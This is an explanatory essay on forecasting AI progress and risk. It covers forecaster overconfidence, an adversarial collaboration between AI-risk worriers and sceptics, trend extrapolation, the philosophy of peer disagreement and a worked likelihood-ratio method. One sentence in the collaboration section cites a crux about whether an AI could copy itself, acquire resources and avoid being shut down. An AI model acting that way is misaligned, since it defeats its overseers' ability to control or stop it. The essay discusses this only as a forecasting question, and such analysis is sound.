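Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who works on machine learning security, asked readers of his website to make 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030. He wanted each forecast to be a range that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. One question was what percentage of human contestants the best AI system would beat in a programming competition, and anyone unsure could have answered "0 to 100".

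*AI forecasting retrospective* (Carlini, 2025) shows that respondents were overconfident without waiting for the 2027 results, because most gave narrow ranges and many of the ranges didn't overlap. On the programming question, no possible result fell inside more than half of the ranges, so at most half of the respondents could be right. About 90% would have been right if they were well calibrated. Respondents were overconfident on every question, including both those who expected AGI soon and those who thought AI was a fad.

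The participants were volunteers answering quickly, so professional forecasters may do better. The result is still a good reason to widen one's own range before arguing about its middle.

### Why short-term accuracy may not carry over

In the Persuasion Tournament, people's short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks, so the best forecasters held no particular view about extinction that everyone else could adopt.

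Superforecasters also showed their skill on questions about a much nearer future than 2100, which is more than 26,000 days away. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could predict which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, Hindustan Times reports.

Forecasters can do well on questions about the next year or two by expecting little to change, because little usually does. This is why the rule that predicted no change did well in the tournament. But transformative AI would be a break with the past, so forecasters can't judge whether it will happen by assuming continuity.

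Forecasts of rare events are also hard to compare, because when an event doesn't happen, that is only weak evidence for one small probability over another. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 independent catastrophes a 0.1% chance and another gives each a 1% chance. If none of them happened, that outcome would be only about 2.5 times as likely under the first forecaster's probabilities as under the second's.

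LEAP covers such events, defining a global catastrophe as one that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of AI causing one by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progresses slowly and 1% if it progresses rapidly. By 2100, the figures rise to 2% and 10%. These forecasts are a useful record of what informed people think, but nobody can show that these people are good at judging such risks.

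The wording of a probability question can change the answer. One critic of expert surveys cites a case in which people's answers differed by a factor of 750,000 depending on the wording.

AI forecasters have a similar limit. They now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but about a year ago they did significantly worse on conditional ones (if X happens, how likely is Y?), according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Experts told the blog they expected gradual improvement.

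### Why the worried and the unworried still disagree

In 2024 the Institute published the results of an *adversarial collaboration*, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried group were all specialists, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. On average, the worried group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%.

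The participants read and discussed one another's arguments and looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their minds. The questions had to resolve by 2030 so that both groups could learn from the answers within a few years.

Neither group moved much towards the other's view. One of the best cruxes was whether an independent evaluator would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The organisers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap of twenty percentage points between the groups by about one point.

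They found little sign that the groups had misunderstood each other. The groups had similar expectations for 2030, and both thought that AI more capable than people at most mental work would probably arrive by 2100. They disagreed about what would happen afterwards, including how hard such systems would be to control and how well society would respond. They also differed in general outlook. The sceptics wanted very strong evidence before predicting an extreme outcome, because the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group thought the arrival of more capable minds would make the past a poor guide.

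The sceptics and the worried group were much closer over longer periods. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery in the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. Much of their apparent disagreement about whether AI was dangerous was therefore about how soon the harm might happen.

The study had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show what most experts think. But it is a reason to doubt that the next model release will settle the argument between AI's enthusiasts and critics, even if both sides forecast the release correctly.

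### Trends against panels

If experts keep underestimating AI, a forecaster might do better to follow the trends directly. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a May 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for this. It says cautious people used to dismiss short timelines as speculation because the arguments for them relied on guesswork, such as comparing the computing power used to train AI with that of the human brain. Now that cautious people can look at how METR's time horizons and AI companies' revenue have grown, the post argues, those who expect AGI to take very long must explain why that growth will slow dramatically.

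The post gives revenue more weight than benchmarks. METR's tasks are unusually well defined, whereas revenue shows what customers will pay for real work. Investors may be caught up in a bubble, but people who use AI every day have a good idea of whether it helps them.

The post gives less weight to surveys. In one by the Forecasting Research Institute, economists considered a scenario in which AI surpasses the best people at research and coding by 2030 and can do nearly all physical tasks. They still predicted economic growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050, with 55% of adults working or looking for work, compared with 61% today. The post suggests that they may not have fully absorbed the scenario. That seems plausible, because although economists can reasonably point to bottlenecks that AI can't remove, few would remain if AI could do nearly everything.

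A commenter replied that AI's revenue also fits an investment bubble, or a set of narrow products that are useful but won't lead to AGI. The commenter noted that Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown 300-fold, from $100 million in 2023 to $30 billion in 2026. Another six years at that rate would take it to $2.7 quadrillion, about 24 times the size of today's world economy. A sandwich chain growing by 15% a year would also overtake the American economy if its growth were extrapolated far enough. To predict when growth will stop, a forecaster needs to explain what is causing it.

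Another commenter replied that nobody had to extend the line that far. If AI revenue reached $1 trillion to $3 trillion a year and was still growing strongly, AI would be doing a noticeable share of the world's office work, which would itself be fairly strong evidence that AGI was near.

The critic is right that revenue so far does little to distinguish AGI from good narrow products, since both would sell well. The bubble explanation is weaker because customers have to keep paying, though some are startups spending investors' money. But the Persuasion Tournament supports the post on a narrower point. Over a few years, extrapolating the trend was at least as accurate as asking experts. Forecasters therefore have good reason to prefer trends to expert panels for next year's benchmark scores, but nobody has shown that extrapolation works for forecasts about 2050.

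The critic also offered a bet that Anthropic's annualised revenue would be below $200 billion on 1 June 2027. At the end of October 2026 it was $81 billion, having grown by $10 billion that month. If it keeps growing by $10 billion a month, it will reach about $151 billion by then, and the critic will win easily. The critic will narrowly lose if revenue instead keeps growing at October's rate of about 14% a month, which would bring it to about $204 billion.

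## How can the evidence be combined into one estimate?

Investors, critics, insiders and forecasters each know something about AI that the others don't, and they often disagree. Anyone who can't judge the technical arguments must first decide whom to believe.

### Whom to trust

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to choose between two experts who disagree:

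- the arguments each expert gives
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what other experts think of their competence, including their qualifications
- their interests and biases
- their track records

Laypeople can often check part of an expert's argument, even if they can rarely check all of it. In the dispute over Apple's puzzle tests, for example, anyone could count the moves an eight-disc puzzle takes. A layperson can also notice when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman considers this a sign of greater knowledge, but he warns that practised debaters can seem better informed than they are, a warning that applies to executives who raise money for a living because they get plenty of practice.

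On interests, Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have chosen to study their most promising drugs, so the gap doesn't prove bias. Even so, a reader could learn little from a company's favourable report and a lot from an unfavourable one. The same applies to an AI company's statements about its own models.

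Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of the five, because anyone may later be able to check a claim that only experts can judge today. In 2000, most people couldn't have said whether Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. Forecasts about next year's AI models can be checked quickly, unlike forecasts about AGI.

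### When equals disagree

Philosophers call someone an *epistemic peer* if they are as likely as you are to be right about a question. In *Epistemology of Disagreement*, Christensen (2007) treats disagreement with a peer as a chance to correct your own mistakes, usually by moving towards the peer's view. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) defends the *equal weight view*, that you should give a peer's conclusion as much weight as your own, even if you happen to have reasoned better.

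Suppose you and a friend watch a long series of horse races, often disagree about who won, and never learn the official results. If you were 70% confident of being right each time, after a hundred disagreements you would conclude that you had got about 70 of them right and were the better judge. Elga calls this absurd, because your only evidence would be your own opinion.

*Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (Kelly, 2011) objects that the equal weight view makes the original evidence irrelevant. Suppose two people study the same evidence, which supports a probability of 20%. One says 20%, and the other misreads it and says 80%. If they average their estimates, both end up at 50%, whatever the evidence supports. Kelly thinks the answer should be below 50%, because the evidence still counts alongside the two opinions.

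But he doesn't think good reasoning entitles anyone to ignore their peers. If a mathematician finds a correct proof and every colleague independently rejects it, the mathematician should become less confident, because even careful people miss errors.

Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, raises a problem for the equal weight view. Philosophers disagree about the view, so anyone who accepts it has to become less confident in it. *More Hope for Conciliationism* says that views of this kind have received mostly negative attention, but argues that one of them is probably right if evidence of your own fallibility should affect what you believe about the world. Whether such evidence should affect those beliefs is still an open question.

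Investors and AI researchers are seldom peers on every question. Elga notes that someone can be your equal at arithmetic but not at ethics. A fund manager's opinion should count for less than fergusq's on whether current algorithms can learn continually, but should usually count for more on what customers will pay. Neither has shown much skill at predicting when someone will discover a better algorithm, so it is reasonable to weight them equally on that question.

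People with very different outlooks may not accept one another as peers. Elga describes two friends who disagree about abortion and most related moral questions. Each thinks the other is wrong about the related questions, so neither has to give the other's view on abortion equal weight. Similarly, a sceptic who thinks enthusiasts misread benchmarks, revenue and past progress won't defer to them about AGI, and they won't defer to the sceptic. That may be consistent, but it lets both groups ignore each other indefinitely. An outsider can instead compare their records on questions whose answers are now known.

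Kelly's view matters most when people can check the argument for themselves. Minsky and Papert had a proof about single-layer networks, so no amount of money invested in those networks would have been a good reason to doubt it. They had no proof for their guess about networks with more layers, so other people's opinions should have counted for much more against it.

Investors and researchers often disagree because they have seen different evidence. Kelly says they should pool their evidence and judge all of it together. When that isn't possible, Elga suggests imagining what the other person would think if they knew what you know. For example, if a weather forecaster gives a 5% chance of rain without knowing that you have been seeding the clouds, you can consider what chance she would give if she knew. Likewise, if an investor bought shares in March, you can consider what they would think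 if they knew about a test result from September.

### A procedure

Kelly compares other people's opinions to litmus paper, which is evidence of acid because it tends to turn red in acid and not otherwise. On this view, a forecaster can treat an investment, a critique and a test result the same way, by asking how much more likely each would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

1. State one claim, with a date and a test that would settle it.
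2. Choose a starting probability, using comparable past cases if there are any.
3. List the evidence on both sides.
4. Estimate each item's likelihood ratio from how probable it would be if the claim were true and if it were false.
5. Discount items that share a source.
6. Multiply the starting odds by the ratios, then change the guesses and see how far the answer moves.

The odds of a claim with probability p are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25.

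Here is an invented claim about timing: by 31 December 2029, an AI system on general sale will learn an unfamiliar office job from four weeks of use, and an independent evaluator will then find that it does at least 80% of a set of new tasks as well as a trained employee. All the numbers below are illustrative.

| Evidence | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Ratio | Running estimate |
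|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | | | 20% |
| Heavy investment in AI | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 29% |
| A published critique | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.78 | 24% |
| A strong independent test result | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 48% |

Heavy investment is fairly likely even if the claim is false, because investors might spend as much on AI that is only good at coding. The critique has a likelihood ratio close to 1 because critics would probably publish one whether or not the claim is true. The test result might be an evaluator's finding that a current system kept improving at a simpler job for a week. That finding is much less likely if the claim is false, so it moves the estimate most.

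In odds, the calculation is 0.25 × 1.6 × 0.78 × 3, or about 0.93, a probability of about 48%. The next table changes one guess at a time and keeps the others fixed.

| Guess | Original value | Lower value | Higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 20% | 10%, giving 29% | 30%, giving 62% |
| Ratio for investment | 1.6 | 1, giving 37% | 2.5, giving 59% |
| Ratio for the critique | 0.78 | 0.5, giving 38% | 1, giving 55% |
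| Ratio for the test | 3 | 1.5, giving 32% | 6, giving 65% |

If all four guesses take their lower values, the estimate is 8%, and if all four take their higher values, it is 87%. The starting probability and the test affect the estimate most, so a forecaster would do better to find out how well the evaluator ran the test than to read more about investors.

The evidence also can't resolve a large disagreement about the starting probability. Someone who started at 0.5%, David Mathers's figure for AGI in the coming decade, would reach only about 2% on the same evidence.

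### Evidence from shared sources

Multiplying ratios assumes that each item adds something new. Goldman shows when a second opinion adds nothing. Suppose one investor has backed a technology and a second then backs it too. The second investment has a ratio of

P(second invests, given that the first did and the claim is true) / P(second invests, given that the first did and the claim is false)

If the second investor is equally likely to follow the first whether the first is right or wrong, the ratio is 1. This holds even if the second investor follows only 40% of the time, so investors who sometimes say no aren't necessarily independent. The second investor's agreement is informative only if they are less likely to follow when the first is wrong. They might, for example, run their own tests or look hard for flaws in the first investor's reasoning.

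Critics can copy one another too. Kelly quotes the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that nearly all Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation accepted a distinction about language that most Harvard-trained ones rejected. Counting the people on each side would mostly measure the size of the two departments. Likewise, ten critics who rely on the same paper don't provide ten independent pieces of evidence.

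Most investors are neither fully independent nor mere copies. If n investors make equally uncertain estimates, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of c, the average of their estimates is as reliable as the average of

n/(1 + (n − 1)c)

independent estimates. Ten investors whose errors correlate at 0.6 therefore count as 10/6.4, or about 1.6 independent investors. A hundred of them would count as only about 1.7, because the formula can never give more than 1/c.

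Ignoring this would distort the worked estimate. If a forecaster treated ten investors as independent evidence, each with a ratio of 1.6, the combined ratio would be about 110 and the final answer would be 98%. Counting them as 1.6 investors gives a combined ratio of about 2.1 and an answer of 55%, though using the formula this way is exact only in simple cases, such as when the errors follow bell curves. If "heavy investment" already refers to the whole industry's spending, a single ratio covers everyone and the answer stays at 48%.

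Different kinds of evidence can also share a source. For example, investors may have spent heavily because of the strong test result. The forecaster should ask how probable the investment was once investors had seen that result. If the investment was 90% likely when the claim is true and 85% likely when the claim is false, the ratio for investment drops from 1.6 to 1.06 and the final estimate drops from 48% to 38%.

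### Averaging opinions

Sometimes a forecaster knows people's probabilities but not their evidence. The simplest way to combine these is *linear pooling*, a weighted average:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

where the weights w add up to 1. *Log-odds pooling* averages the logarithms of the odds instead:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = w₁ ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) + w₂ ln(p₂/(1 − p₂)) + …

If an investor gives a claim a 40% probability and a critic gives it 2%, equal weights produce 21% by the linear method and about 10% by the log-odds method.

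If the critic says one in a million instead of 2%, the linear average only falls from 21% to 20%, although the critic's estimate is 20,000 times lower. The log-odds average falls to 0.08%, so one overconfident person can nearly decide the result. If anyone says exactly zero, the log-odds average is zero, whatever everyone else thinks.

Both methods also fail when people have separate evidence for the same conclusion. Suppose two researchers start at 10%, run independent experiments, and each reach 30%. Either average gives 30%. But each experiment had a likelihood ratio of about 3.9, so together they justify an estimate of about 62%. Asking the researchers for their results is therefore better than averaging their estimates.

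When nobody will share their evidence, a forecaster can calculate both averages, giving more weight to people who have done well on similar questions. If the two averages are far apart, the result depends heavily on which method is used, and reporting a single figure would hide that.

### Which evidence bears on which claim?

The same evidence can be strong for one claim and nearly useless for another. This table gives a rough judgement of how much each kind of evidence should usually count.

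| Evidence | Capability | Timing | Revenue | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent test of a current system | Strong | Moderate | Weak | Weak |
| Weakness that persists through several generations of models | Strong | Moderate | Weak | Weak |
| Argument about an architecture | Strong if proven | Weak unless it also covers new designs | Weak | Weak |
| Private funding round | Very weak | Weak | Moderate | Weak, as sceptics can't bet against it |
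| Data-centre spending | Very weak | Moderate, as it also buys computing power | Moderate | Weak |
| Audited revenue | Weak | Weak | Strong | Moderate |
| Fall in share prices | Very weak | Weak unless it cuts funding | Depends on the cause | Moderate |
| Long-term bond yields | Very weak | Weak, but count against near-certainty | Very weak | Very weak |
| Insider's account of an unreleased model | Moderate | Moderate for the next year | Weak | Weak |
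| Forecast from someone with a good record | Weak | Moderate | Moderate | Weak |

Most of the investors' evidence is about revenue and most of the critics' is about capability, so neither supports a claim about timing without an extra assumption.

### A record funding round and a crash

Suppose an AI laboratory announces the largest private funding round in history. The worked estimate already includes heavy investment, so the forecaster should ask how surprising one more large round is. In a growing industry, new records are common whether or not AI will soon learn office jobs. A round that was 90% likely if the claim is true and 85% likely if it is false would raise the estimate from 48% to about 50%.

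Some details would justify a larger change. If investors had tested an unreleased model and would pay only after it learned an unfamiliar job, the test would make the round informative. Circular financing from chip suppliers would make the round less informative. The round might also speed up progress by paying for computing power, but the two probabilities can already allow for that, so the forecaster shouldn't adjust for it separately.

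Using the probabilities from the earlier example about November 2026, suppose a fall that large was 30% likely if the claim is true and 35% likely if it is false. A crash would then lower the estimate from 48% to 44%. But a forecaster who lowers the estimate after a crash must also raise it after a month without one. The ratio for such a month would be 0.70/0.65, which would raise the estimate from 48% to 50%.

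The cause of a crash can matter more than its size. If shares fell because customers had cancelled contracts after AI systems failed to learn their work, the ratio might be one-third (5% divided by 15%), which would cut the estimate to 24%. The forecaster would then be learning from the customers, and should count the cancellations and the crash as one piece of evidence.

### Is the evidence from investment one-sided?

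Some sceptics say that a lack of investment would be strong evidence against AGI arriving soon, but that plenty of investment is only weak evidence for it. Similarly, if computers still couldn't play chess, AGI would look very remote, but Deep Blue's victory in 1997 didn't show that AGI was near.

It is coherent to treat heavy investment as weak evidence that AGI is near and little investment as strong evidence that it isn't. Suppose heavy investment is 99% likely if AGI is near and 70% likely if it isn't. Heavy investment then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, which raises a 20% estimate that AGI is near to 26%. Little investment has a ratio of 1% to 30%, or one-thirtieth, which cuts the same 20% estimate to 0.8%.

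But this depends on heavy investment being almost certain if AGI is near. With the worked example's figures of 80% and 50%, heavy investment raises the estimate from 20% to 29% and light investment lowers it to 9%, so the two changes are about the same size.

Whether AGI would need heavy investment first depends on how it is built. If it comes from scaling up today's methods, it needs enormous data centres and could hardly arrive soon without the money to build them. If it depends on a new algorithm for continual learning, a small group might find the algorithm before most investors noticed. Neural networks, for instance, advanced in the 1980s after years with little funding. The argument from investment is therefore strongest for people who expect scaling to work, and weaker for a sceptic like fergusq, who thinks AGI needs a discovery.

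A sceptic also cannot use it to dismiss investment altogether. If a lack of investment would lower the estimate, heavy investment must raise it at least a little, because the possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities, average out to the starting one. In the 99% and 70% example, heavy investment had about a 76% chance of occurring and would raise the estimate from 20% to 26%, while its absence would lower it to 0.8%. The weighted average is 0.76 × 26% + 0.24 × 0.8%, or about 20%.

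### Are invented numbers worse than none?

Nobody knows whether the ratio for investment is 1.6, 1.2 or 3, so 48% looks far more exact than it is. That is a good reason not to quote it alone. On these guesses, a better summary would be "around even, but it could easily be 30% or 65%".

A judgement stated without numbers still depends on a guess. Someone who says that investors' confidence "strongly suggests" AGI is near is assuming that investors would have behaved differently if it weren't, but readers can't tell how differently. Stating the assumption as a number lets critics challenge it. For example, a critic can accept the 0.8 for heavy investment but argue that the 0.5 should be 0.75 because coding tools sell so well, which would reduce the estimate from 48% to 38%.

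A more serious danger is that people will choose ratios that give the answer they want. They can guard against this by writing the ratios down before they see the evidence. Before an evaluator publishes a test's results, a sceptic and an enthusiast could each state how likely a good result would be if the claim were true and if it were false. If they agree on the ratio but not on the starting point, more tests of that kind should gradually bring them together. If they disagree about the ratio, they should first argue about whether the test measures what it is supposed to.

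The method also can't reveal evidence that the forecaster left out. A mistake about shared sources can distort the estimate more than a poor guess at a ratio. Treating ten similar investors as independent changed the estimate by 50 percentage points, more than any single change in the table of guesses.

How much precision a forecaster needs depends on the decision. If the worked estimate were about superintelligence, 8% and 87% would both exceed the 1% that Chappell's argument for precautions requires. Someone deciding whether to bet at even odds would need a much narrower range, and with evidence this uncertain should probably decline.
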